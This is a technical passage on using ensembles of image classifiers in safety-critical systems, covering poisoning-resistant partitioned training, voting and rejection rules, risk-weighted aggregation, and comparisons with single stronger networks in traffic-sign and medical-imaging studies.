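An attacker poisons training data by tampering with it. In a standard deep ensemble, a single poisoned image reaches every member. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) prevents this by dividing the training data into separate parts and training one member on each. A fixed formula assigns each image to a part using only that image's content (in the experiments, the sum of its pixel values). Adding or removing one image therefore changes one part, one member and at most one vote.

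Suppose that 250 members classify a sign, with 150 voting for "20", 60 for "70" and 40 for other classes. In the worst case, each added or removed image makes one member switch from "20" to "70", which narrows the gap of 90 votes by two. After 45 such changes, the vote is tied at 105 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class listed first, so the result is guaranteed to withstand up to 45 added or removed images if "20" is listed before "70", and up to 44 otherwise.

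An altered image counts twice, as one removal and one addition, because altering it may move it to a different part and so affect two members. The guarantee for this sign therefore covers 22 altered images. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, in which poisoned training images train a network to respond to a special mark on later images. It does not cover adversarial examples that work without any poisoning. It also does not establish that "20" is correct, only that poisoning within this limit would not change the answer.

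This protection lowers accuracy because each member learns from very little data. In the table, the median guarantee is the number of training images that can be added or removed with half of the test images still both correctly classified and protected.

| Dataset | Members | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
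| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 100 members, each learned from about 390 traffic sign images, roughly nine per class. Adding members raises the largest possible guarantee, but on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs it made the members so inaccurate that the typical guarantee shrank. The example with 150 votes is also optimistic for a hard task, since with 250 members on CIFAR-10 the correct class received only about 88 votes on average.

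*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several members on each image in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a classifier needs at least n training images to get a given test image right, a training set of N images can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If so, partitioning is already close to the best possible defence, provided that the members learn as much as possible from few images.

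A pretrained backbone would let each member learn from fewer images, but the guarantee would not cover the backbone's training data. The proof requires that each training image affect only one part, whereas a poisoned image in the backbone's training data could influence all 250 members. In Levine and Feizi's variant with shared features, the members use features learned from all the training images without their labels. Sharing features raised accuracy on traffic signs with 100 members from 55.9% to 96.8%, but the variant guarantees protection only against changed labels and assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. A developer who builds the members on a downloaded backbone can claim the guarantee only for the images used to train the members afterwards, and has to establish separately that the backbone is trustworthy.

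## What should the system do when members disagree?

When members disagree, the system should take the action that does the least harm whichever member is right. That may mean braking, obeying the lower speed limit or withholding a classification. The designer chooses this action in advance by selecting a combining rule. Selecting the rule is a safety decision because it determines how many false alarms the system raises to avoid one missed hazard, and how many right answers it withholds to avoid one wrong one.

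### A pedestrian, a tumour and a traffic sign

Suppose A and B from the running example decide whether a pedestrian is in view. Each misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear scenes. They make each type of mistake together in 3.1% of scenes. Majority voting adds a third member, C, with the same error rates and the same overlap with A and with B.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms in clear scenes | Scenes passed to a fallback |
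|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 5% | 5% | none |
| A or B detects | 3.1% | 6.9% | none |
| A and B both detect | 6.9% | 3.1% | none |
| A and B agree, otherwise rejection | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Majority of A, B and C | 3.1–6.9% | 3.1–6.9% | none |

The majority figures are ranges because they depend on whether the three pairs share the same failures. If A and B failed independently, the "A or B" rule would miss 0.25% of pedestrians but would raise false alarms in 9.75% of clear scenes.

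With averaging, the choice of threshold involves the same trade-off. If member A outputs a pedestrian probability of 0.9 and member B outputs 0.1, the average is 0.5. The system will brake if its threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.6.

The right choice depends on how common the hazard is. If one scene in ten contains a pedestrian, 10,000 scenes produce 380 disagreements, 38 with a pedestrian and 342 without. Braking at every disagreement causes nine needless stops for each additional pedestrian detected, which is worthwhile if missing a pedestrian does more than nine times as much harm as a needless stop. On a motorway, pedestrians are much rarer and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the same rule could do more harm than good.

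If a tumour classifier had the same error rates and one scan in 100 contained a tumour, its members would again disagree on 380 of 10,000 scans, but only about four of those 380 would contain a tumour. Sending all 380 to a radiologist requires about 100 readings for each additional tumour found. A hospital may well accept this, because a second reading carries little risk and the patient can usually wait for it.

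When one member reads a traffic sign as "20" and the other reads it as "70", the rule "any member detects" does not directly apply, but the designer can compare the expected harm of each answer. Suppose the averaged probabilities are 0.4 for "20" and 0.6 for "70", and the designer assigns a harm of 10 to reading a 20 as a 70 and a harm of 1 to the reverse mistake. Answering "70" has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and answering "20" has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The system should therefore answer "20", although "70" is more probable. This method works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

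The same reasoning applies to rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) attributes the basic rule to Chow, who showed in 1970 that a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If the loss from rejecting is 0.5 in the example, the system should reject the sign. That number is hard to set because a delay and an injury have no common unit. A developer can avoid setting it by fixing the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers and then rejecting as few images as possible.

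A developer can compare voting rules by storing the members' outputs once and scoring every candidate rule on them. This avoids the circularity that *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* warns of, in which a score such as mAP can be calculated only after someone has chosen a rule. The paper proposes choosing the rule from coverage and certainty instead, but these measures count a missed pedestrian and a false detection alike, so they cannot settle the trade-off between the two errors.

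### Disagreement as a warning, and its blind spot

In the running example, a system that accepts an answer only when its members choose the same class rejects 440 of the 10,000 traffic signs (4.4%). Of the answers it accepts, 2.6% are wrong, compared with 5% of a single member's answers.

If the members' errors were independent, both would be right on 9,025 images and both wrong on 25. At most 25 of 9,050 accepted answers (about 0.28%) would then be wrong. The system would also reject at least 950 images, more than twice as many as before, because members with independent errors disagree more often. A low rejection rate can therefore suggest that the members share their errors.

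*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) separates rejections that withhold a wrong answer from those that withhold a right one. If A is the main classifier and B only checks it, the 440 rejections withhold 250 of A's 500 errors and 190 of its right answers. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning about individual images, but it misses the other 250 errors, on which both members choose the same wrong class.

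The blind spot can be much larger in some operating conditions. In the earlier breakdown by day and night, each member's error rate rises from 3% in daytime to 23% at night. But disagreement in which exactly one member is wrong barely increases, from 3.8% of images to 4.0%. Between 17% and 22% of the answers the system accepts at night are wrong, depending on how many of the 60 failures with different wrong classes occur at night. An engineer who monitored only the rejection rate could overlook the problem.

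Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, tested classifiers that can withhold answers. They used three image collections, of flowers, food and facial expressions, and altered some of the test images to imitate unfamiliar conditions. One network, DenseNet121, withheld every answer with a confidence below 0.8. On average across the collections, it was right on 62.2% of images, wrong on 5.1%, and withheld an answer on 32.7%. A second network, InceptionV3, was wrong on 6.5% with the same threshold. About 4% of images received wrong answers from both networks despite the threshold, so InceptionV3 was also wrong on most of the images that DenseNet121 got wrong.

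Khokhar and colleagues also combined three classifiers of this kind with a k-out-of-n vote. Voting left the fewest wrong answers overall of any arrangement they tested, but it also rejected many pictures. It rejected 90% of the altered faces but only 37% of the altered flowers and 25% of the altered food pictures. Not every altered picture needed rejecting, because a network may still recognise a rotated flower.

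A separate classifier that checked for unusual inputs rejected 83% to 99% of the altered images. This result may be unreliable, because the same check rejected only 3.2% of images on average elsewhere in the study, which seems too few if about a fifth of the test images were altered. Still, an input check can catch unfamiliar images on which the members agree, so it is a sensible addition to voting.

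Some classifiers are trained to reject inputs without a second member or a separate check. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes this approach as a poor fit for current practice, because developers often start from an existing open-source model and would have to retrain it completely. A developer can instead compare two members' outputs without changing either network.

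### Weighting votes by risk

Standard training treats every class as equally important. Alpizar Santana (2022) objects in *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles* that this makes a self-driving car's detector give a bird the same emphasis as a pedestrian. One way to correct this is to change the rule that combines the members' outputs, as Gao and colleagues did for traffic signs.

They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate each one. They gave every possible confusion between two signs a severity level of 0, 1 or 2, and converted these levels to scores of 0, 1 and 10. To calculate a network's risk score, they multiplied the share of images on which each confusion occurred by its severity score, then added the results. Each network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score.

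The ensemble consisted of AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same German traffic signs. The researchers used half of the 12,630 test images to set each model's weight and the other half to evaluate the system. The weights were 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. The researchers then repeated the evaluation on a new random split and added an attack called projected gradient descent, which alters an image in ten small steps. The table shows this second evaluation, with a limit of 0.03 on the change to each pixel. Severe errors are those at level 2.

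| Classifier or rule | Accuracy, unaltered | Severe errors, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Severe errors, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 33 | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 20 | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 16 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 16 | 61.7% | 338 |
| Averaging | 98.3% | 15 | 61.9% | 66 |
| Weighted averaging | 98.4% | 14 | 62.2% | 48 |

On unaltered images, weighted averaging made two fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 alone. In the first evaluation, it made 11 severe errors and EfficientNetB0 made 17. Both differences favour weighted averaging, but the counts are too small to establish how large the benefit is. The researchers also tried weights proposed by the language model GPT-4o. These raised accuracy to 98.6% in the second evaluation but caused 45 minor errors (level 1) instead of 28, so the most accurate rule was not the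 safest by the researchers' own measure.

Under attack, the three combining rules were almost equally accurate, but majority voting made seven times as many severe errors as weighted averaging. Part of the reason is probably that Gao and colleagues settled three-way disagreements by using AlexNet's answer, even though it was the least accurate member.

The attack results don't establish that the ensemble resists attackers. Gao and colleagues mainly compare it with AlexNet, and even the best rule was wrong on 38% of attacked images. The individual networks and the ensemble also seem to have been tested on different altered images, because the weighted vote was right on 60.7% of attacked images and EfficientNetB0 on only 55.5%. A weighted vote on the members' top classes should always return EfficientNetB0's answer, since that network has 57% of the weight, and the two did have identical results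 on unaltered images. The researchers describe no attack aimed at all three members together, which is the relevant test for an ensemble.

The severity levels are also open to dispute. In the matrix for the German signs, reading a stop sign as "go right" or as a general danger warning has level 0, meaning no safety risk, even though a vehicle that made either mistake might not stop. Since the weights and the safety score both depend on this matrix, an error in it can make a dangerous system look safe. Road safety experts who did not build the classifier should therefore review the matrix.

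Giving each network a single weight is a coarse correction, because a network that is weak overall but best at recognising stop signs gets a low weight for stop signs too. The expected-harm calculation described above avoids this by applying the severity scores to the possible answers for each image.

### Weights that change from image to image

*Harnessing Explainability to Improve ML Ensemble Resilience* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, 2024) proposes resetting the members' voting weights for each uncertain image. In its example, three networks trained on German traffic signs with 30% of the labels wrong were shown a "slippery road" sign. ConvNet and DeconvNet both classified the sign as "dangerous curve left" and outvoted VGG11, which classified it correctly. All three had a confidence below 0.5.

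The researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, and compared the resulting maps for each pair of networks. Their measure is 1 when two maps correspond perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.72 for the two networks that were wrong, and 0.53 and 0.36 for the pairs that included VGG11. Networks that rely on the same pixels provide less independent evidence, so the researchers propose giving them less weight.

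This may not change the result. If each weight were inversely proportional to a network's average similarity to the others, VGG11 would get 39% of the weight and the other two 61% combined. The right answer would win only if VGG11 were sufficiently more confident than they were. The method also assumes that the network with the unusual map deserves more trust, but a map can be unusual because the network relies on an irrelevant part of the image.

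Chan and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They examined 30 uncertain mispredictions, and in the vast majority at least one of two networks was right. However, neither the similarity of the maps nor the confidence reliably separated these cases from those in which both networks were wrong. They have not yet shown how to set the weights. The maps take time to calculate, so the system would calculate them only for low-confidence answers. A confident same-class failure would therefore pass unchanged.

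### What rejection requires

Rejection is safe only if the rest of the system can handle a missing answer. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* that a missing answer is easier to handle than a wrong one because the system can detect it immediately. But the FMEA worksheet by Gao and colleagues lists "failure to produce any output" as a separate hazard, since a vehicle may then ignore an important sign. Their severity scores cover only misclassifications, so they can't be used to compare a rejection with an error.

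The fallback depends on the application, and *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* describes several cases. A car that cannot read a sign might consult map data or alert the driver, while a rejection by a pedestrian detector would probably trigger emergency braking. Railway systems already treat a component that produces no output for several cycles as faulty and can move to a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its other systems have to keep working without the classifier's output.

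There must also be time to use the fallback. If a car travelling at 50 km/h can first read a sign from 50 metres away, it has 3.6 seconds to reject the initial result, make any further attempts and brake. A closer image may resolve the disagreement, but not if snow covers the sign in every frame. In an arrangement called recovery blocks, the second classifier runs only when the first rejects. This saves computation on most images but is slowest on the difficult ones, so the designer has to plan for the time that all the classifiers take together.

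Finally, the rejection rate has to be tolerable. A car that passes 100 signs an hour and rejects 4.4% of them would need its fallback about four times an hour. This may be acceptable if the fallback is a map lookup, but probably not if the driver has to take over each time. DenseNet121's rejection rate of 32.7% would make it useless for most driving tasks, although a hospital could still use such a classifier to sort scans if it had enough staff to read the rejected ones. Developers should measure the rate separately for each operating condition, because rejections may cluster in fog or at night, when the fallback may also work less well.

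### The combiner as a single point of failure

Every answer passes through the software that applies the combining rule, so one fault there can make the final answer wrong even when every member is right, no matter how many members there are. For example, the combiner might treat class 14 as "stop" for both members when one supplier numbered its classes differently. It might also compare A's answer for the current camera frame with B's answer for the previous one.

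A member that stops responding is another danger. If the combiner then accepts the remaining member's answer, the system has lost its redundancy and may give no sign of it. The designer should specify how the system handles a late or missing answer. In a two-member system, the safest default is usually to treat it as a disagreement. The designer should choose the rule for ties just as carefully, as the use of AlexNet in the traffic sign study illustrates.

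A confidence threshold chosen for one member may be wrong for its replacement. In tests on network traffic data, Khokhar and colleagues applied the same threshold of 0.8 to several classifiers. It rejected none of the answers from a decision tree, which always reported full confidence, but 62% of the answers from another simple classifier.

In stacking, the combiner is itself a trained classifier that takes the members' answers as input. In the same study, stacking improved accuracy on some two-class tasks with tabular data but did not do particularly well on images. Stacking also adds a component that can learn mistakes from faulty labels.

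A simple vote is much easier to verify than averaging or a trained combiner that takes probabilities as input. With 43 sign classes and the option of giving no answer, each member has 44 possible outputs, so two members can produce only 1,936 combinations and three can produce 85,184. A developer can test the vote on every combination, which is not possible when the inputs are probabilities.

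## When is an ensemble preferable to a single network?

An ensemble is preferable when it lets through fewer dangerous errors than the best single network that could be built with the same resources. In recent studies of vision models, ensembles often performed only slightly better than their best member, and a stronger single network sometimes outperformed them.

### The equal-cost comparison

Suppose a car's computer has 40 milliseconds to classify each image, and A and B from the running example need 20 milliseconds each. The developer could run both, or run one larger network, D, that needs all 40. A fair test gives the pair and D the same memory, power and labelled data. If B was trained on 50,000 newly labelled images, D should be trained on them too. The developer should also tune D as carefully as the pair, and test A alone, because it needs half the time and may be good enough.

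Many studies compare an ensemble with its average member. Weak members lower that average, and a developer who wanted a single network would choose the best one, so the comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage. Researchers used 10,830 single-breast exams to test 1,537 of the algorithms submitted to a breast-screening challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The top three algorithms combined detected 60.7% of cancers. That was about 33 percentage points more than the median algorithm, which detected 27.6%, but only about 12 points more than the top-ranked algorithm, which detected 48.6%.

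Even those 12 points may overstate the benefit. The combination raised a false alarm in 1.2% of exams without cancer, compared with 0.5% for the top algorithm. If its threshold had been lowered to allow as many false alarms, the top algorithm alone might have found some of the additional cancers.

### How bad a majority vote can be

A majority vote can be wrong more often than its average member, but never more than twice as often. In the example below, three members classify ten images, and members that are wrong on the same image predict the same wrong class.

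| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Images 4–10 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | wrong | wrong | right | right | 20% |
| Member 2 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 20% |
| Member 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |
| Majority vote | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 30% |

A majority vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members, because the vote can be wrong on an image only if at least half of the members are wrong on it. For example, if the vote is wrong on 10% of images, the members' average error rate must be at least 5%. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, trace this bound to work from 1998.

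With three members, at least two must be wrong for the vote to be wrong, so the vote's error rate can be at most 1.5 times the average, as in the table. Larger ensembles can come closer to the limit. *When are ensembles really effective?* describes a pattern in which slightly more than half of the members fail on the same images and the rest make no errors. For example, if 51 of 101 members are wrong on the same 10% of images, the average error rate is 5.05% and the vote is wrong on 10%.

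The limit does not apply to averaged probabilities. In a two-class task, one member that gives the wrong class a probability of 1 overrides two members that give the right class 0.55. If each of three members did this on different images, the averaged output would be wrong three times as often as the average member.

Such patterns seem to be rare. *When are ensembles really effective?* defines a condition, called competence, that excludes them. For example, images on which 30% to 50% of the members are wrong must be at least as common as images on which 50% to 70% are wrong, and the same must hold for every other pair of ranges that mirror each other around one half. The ten-image case fails this test because no image has exactly one wrong member. The condition held in the image tasks tested and was slightly violated in two language tasks. A competent ensemble's vote is never worse than its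 average member, but it can be worse than its best member.

Kim and colleagues propose a tighter limit for separately trained networks that classify all their training images correctly. They conjecture that the share of images on which most members are wrong is less than 4/3 of the average double-fault rate across pairs of members. All but one of the ensembles of this kind that they tested fitted the conjecture. If A and B were a typical pair from a large ensemble, their double-fault rate of 3.1% would limit the vote's error rate to about 4.1%, compared with 5% for one member. The actual error rate could be much lower, but the conjecture would guarantee a reduction of only about 0.9 percentage points, and the ensemble would need many times the computation of a single network.

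### Accuracy, calibration and unfamiliar images

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles mainly to estimate uncertainty better. They compared the method with approximate Bayesian methods, which treat a network's weights as uncertain quantities. Later studies found that ensembles also performed better than their single members on images unlike the training data, and developers adopted them for safety-critical uses. Those findings left open whether one larger network would perform just as well.

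*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one wider network. It used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Both options scored 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of similar photographs. They also tended to improve on a single ResNet18 on the same images. The correlation between their gains on each image was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

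The researchers then looked at unfamiliar images more broadly, using 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles, including those that combine different architectures, followed the same trend. They were more accurate on unfamiliar images because they were more accurate in general, so a single network that matches an ensemble on familiar images would be expected to do as well on unfamiliar ones.

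Disagreement among ensemble members can warn that an image is unfamiliar, but one network's confidence values may provide much of the same warning with a fraction of the computation. Abe and colleagues found that members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but that each member also became less certain on them. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the members' predictions differed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones.

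These results have two important limits. Abe and colleagues matched the ensemble and the larger network on performance rather than compute, and they acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. They also measured average performance and did not report how many confident, dangerous errors each option makes, which a safety reviewer would want to know.

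*When are ensembles really effective?* also reports experiments on ensembles of five ResNet18 networks. In some of these ensembles, the members disagreed less often than they were wrong, as A and B do. The networks in those ensembles had all classified their training images perfectly, and ensembles of such networks gained much less from voting than others did. Many modern vision networks are large enough to fit their training data this closely.

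More recent studies find a clearer benefit for calibration than for accuracy. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks correctly classified 57.5% of images from a shifted test set, compared with 55.8% for a single network. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points for the ensemble and 32 for the single network. A 21-point gap is still too large to take the ensemble's confidence at face value on those images. The single network had the same design as each ensemble member, so this experiment also does not settle whether an ensemble is better than a single network that uses the same total compute.

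*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) covers networks built on DINO, a family of pretrained vision backbones. Deep ensembles were more accurate than a single network throughout, and they were well calibrated on most datasets. On Oxford Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs, they were accurate but poorly calibrated. A developer therefore has to measure an ensemble's calibration on the intended task.

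Combining networks adds little accuracy when the single network is already strong. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which systems label every pixel of an outdoor scene. The team combined three networks chosen for their different pretraining objectives. The ensemble scored 75.40% on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, while the best single network scored 75.12%.

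Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, found that ensembles did not outperform the best of six networks. The choice of network mattered far more, but this showed up only on images from another collection. Accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 95.6% on the ordinary test set and from 77.6% to 95.0% on 1,675 images from the other collection. The ordinary test was also too easy, since 36% of its images had a near-duplicate in the training data. An ensemble might have protected against choosing the wrong network, but testing on images from another source addresses the problem more directly.

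### A chest X-ray ensemble and a stronger single network

*Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model...* (Seelaboyina and Khan, 2026) provides an unusually complete comparison from medical imaging. The study uses ChestX-ray14, a public collection labeled for 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. The test set contains 25,596 images of 2,797 patients, none of whom appear in the training or validation data.

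The ensemble averaged the outputs of five networks with different architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The alternative was EVA-X-S, a smaller network pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays. The researchers trained every network twice, once with settings they chose for the ensemble and once with settings based on those published for EVA-X. The scores in the table are AUROCs averaged over the 14 findings. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random image with a finding a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

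| Classifier | AUROC, ensemble's settings | AUROC, EVA-X settings | Time per image | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (best ImageNet network) | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.40 ms | 7 million |
| Average of five ImageNet networks | 0.814 | 0.817 | 1.81 ms | 217 million |
| EVA-X-S | 0.798 | 0.828 | 0.23 ms | 22 million |
| Average of DenseNet121 and EVA-X-S | – | 0.829 | 0.63 ms | 29 million |

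With the EVA-X settings, EVA-X-S beat the five-network ensemble by 0.011 AUROC and took about an eighth of the time. To see how much of this lead the choice of patients could explain, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of patients, keeping each patient's images together. The 95% interval for the lead was 0.008 to 0.014. AUROC was still calculated over individual images, so patients with many X-rays influence it more.

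The gain came from using a stronger network rather than from combining networks. Replacing DenseNet121 with EVA-X-S raised the score by 0.023. Averaging the two raised it by only another 0.001, within the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. The average of all six networks scored 0.826, slightly less than EVA-X-S alone.

The same data also show the problem with average members. With the EVA-X settings, the five ImageNet networks had a mean score of 0.797. Their ensemble scored 0.020 above that mean and 0.012 above its best member, but still below the best network available.

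Whether the ensemble outperformed the single network depended on the training settings. With the settings chosen for the ensemble, EVA-X-S scored only 0.798, which was 0.017 below the ensemble. A developer who tunes only the ensemble can therefore wrongly conclude that it is better. Published scores can't safely replace a new test, because the released training script for EVA-X keeps whichever version of the network scores highest on the test set. Seelaboyina and Khan used validation data to select theirs.

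Averaging did not improve calibration. The ensemble's original training settings gave extra weight to images with a finding, which distorted the probabilities. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.38 to 0.44 for the five members and 0.40 for the ensemble. Rescaling each member's probabilities on validation images reduced the ensemble's gap to 0.01, and EVA-X-S reached the same gap with its own settings.

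The comparison was unequal because EVA-X-S had been trained on many more chest X-rays than the ImageNet networks, although without labels, and has a different architecture. All the results come from one collection, whose labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports. AUROC also does not measure how many cases a model misses at a chosen threshold. With thresholds chosen on validation data, one version of the ensemble missed 39% of the 2,665 images with a collapsed lung, and the study gives no such figure for EVA-X-S. The result is good evidence about where the accuracy came from, but it does not establish that either option is safe enough for a hospital.

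### Cheaper alternatives

Several methods provide part of an ensemble's benefit with less computation, but most of them lose the little protection that an ensemble has against failures with a common cause.

| Option | Computation per image | Protection against common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep ensemble | One network per member | None against faults in the shared data, labels or camera |
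| Weight averaging | One network | None |
| Several output heads on one backbone | Slightly more than one network | None against faults in the backbone, data, labels or camera |
| Test-time augmentation | One run per altered copy | None, except against some effects of framing or noise |
| Distillation | One network | None |
| Checker trained on the same data | One network and the checker | None against faults in the data or labels |
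| Checker with separate information | One network and the checker | Protects against faults that do not affect that information |

Weight averaging merges several trained networks into one by averaging their weights. It usually works only if the networks' weights are similar, for instance because a developer fine-tuned them all from the same pretrained network. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), such networks tend to end up too close together to provide the diversity an ensemble needs. Averaging their weights may therefore lose little compared with running them all. However, the merged network gives only one answer, so the system can no longer detect disagreement.

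Output heads are small final parts that share one backbone, so they take very little computation to run. In BatchEnsemble, a related method, members share most of their weights throughout the network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that these members barely disagreed and that the ensemble behaved almost like a single network. Members that share weights can still perform well on average. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, a method whose members differ only in a small set of adjustments to one pretrained network was more accurate than a full deep ensemble. But the members are likely to share that network's blind spots.

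Another approach, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times and switches off random parts of it each time. It gave some of the benefits of an ensemble in the ResNet-18 experiments but was often less accurate than a single network in the DINO experiments.

*Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) reduces the computation needed for training by adding noise to a network's weights to create more members. Its ensembles matched standard ones on corrupted images but were less well calibrated. They also need as much computation to run as any other ensemble of the same size, and in a vehicle this matters more than the computation needed for training.

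Test-time augmentation combines one network's predictions for several altered copies of an image. It adds little if the copies produce the same errors, as they mostly did in Machida's traffic sign experiment. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. It can preserve part of the ensemble's accuracy, but if all members classify a snow-covered "20" as "70" with high confidence, the new network learns to do the same. Distillation also leaves no separate member predictions to check for disagreement.

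A checker accepts or rejects a network's answer without having to classify the image itself. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues built a chain of three traffic sign networks, each with a checker trained to predict whether its network would be right. If a checker rejects its network's answer, the image moves to the next network, and if the last checker also rejects the answer, the system rejects the image. The first network alone was wrong on 37.5% of 12,630 test images, while the whole chain was wrong on 7.9% and rejected 28.0%.

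Most of this improvement came from the first checker. With only the first network and its checker, the system would have been wrong on 5.5% of images and rejected 41.7%. The other two networks turned 1,436 of those rejections into right answers and 303 into wrong ones. A better first network would have helped far more. In the study by Gao and colleagues, EfficientNetB0 was wrong on 1.8% of a random half of the same test set and rejected none.

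These checkers were trained on the same labelled images as the networks, so they can fail on the same inputs. A checker with separate information is more valuable. Suppose all the signs in the running example are speed limits, and a digital map contains the correct limit for 97% of them and an outdated limit for the other 3%. The system accepts A's answer only if it matches the map. If the map's mistakes are unrelated to A's, at most 15 of A's 500 errors get through, compared with 250 when B is the check. However, the system rejects more answers, about 7.7% instead of 4.4%. Temporary signs at roadworks may be both hard to read and missing from the map, so the developer would have to test them separately.

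### Choosing between an ensemble and one network

An ensemble is the better choice if most of these conditions hold:

- The members learned from different data or use different sensors, and tests show that they seldom make the same dangerous error.
- The system has a safe fallback for rejected images, with enough time to use it.
- A larger or better pretrained network is unavailable, or no longer improves the results.
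- The hardware can run several small networks side by side but can't run one large network in time.

One network is the better choice in these situations:

- A network pretrained on the same kind of image is clearly stronger than the proposed members.
- All members would start from one backbone and learn from the same labels.
- The main problem is faulty labels, missing training images or a poor camera. Money spent on better data or equipment would then do more than a second network.
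- The system must always give an answer, and voting does not improve on the best member.

Before training a large ensemble, a developer can estimate its majority vote error from only three trained members, using a method from Kim and colleagues. They report that the method's predictions were fairly accurate on several image tasks.

The developer should compare the options by the number of wrong answers each accepts at the same rejection rate. A and B together reject 440 of the 10,000 images and accept 250 wrong answers. Suppose that D, the larger network that takes the same computation to run, is wrong on 400 images. If D rejects its 440 least confident answers and these include more than 150 of its errors, it accepts fewer than 250 wrong answers and does better than the pair. The developer should also test A alone in this way. If its 440 least confident answers include more than 250 of its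 500 errors, B is not worth running.

The developer should repeat this count for each operating condition and each dangerous confusion, using images from sources that did not supply the training data. Suppose D accepts 260 wrong answers, 10 of which misread a 20 as a 70, while the pair accepts 250, 36 of which make that mistake. D is then probably safer, even though it accepts more wrong answers overall.

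## How much reliability can test data support?

Testing can support a claim of about one error in 10,000 images if the developer can collect and correctly label some 30,000 images that represent the system's use. Supporting a much smaller error rate would take more images than anyone can label. With an ensemble, the developer could instead test each member against a modest target and multiply the measured error rates, but this is valid only if the members fail independently.

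### The failure-free test

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share p of images. The probability that it gets n independent images all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The developer wants this probability to be no more than some small value α, so that a classifier with error rate p would rarely pass. Solving for n gives:

n = −ln(α) / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 images with no errors, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If the classifier makes one error during the test, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 images, and if it makes two, about 63,000.

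The 95% confidence level means that a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the classifier meets the target, which also depends on what the assessor knew about the classifier beforehand.

### Multiplying the members' error rates

If two members fail independently and each is wrong on 1% of images, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The developer can then test each member against the 1% limit and split the 5% risk equally between the two tests. Each member needs −ln(0.025) / 0.01, or about 370 failure-free images, for a total of about 740 instead of 30,000.

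At the running example's error correlation of 0.60, two such members would both be wrong on about 0.6% of images, sixty times the target. Testing each member on 370 images would not reveal this, because it measures only individual error rates. To reach the target at this correlation, each member's error rate would have to be about 1 in 6,000. Proving that takes about 22,000 images per member, so two separate test sets would together need more images than a direct test of the pair.

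### The calculation for automated driving

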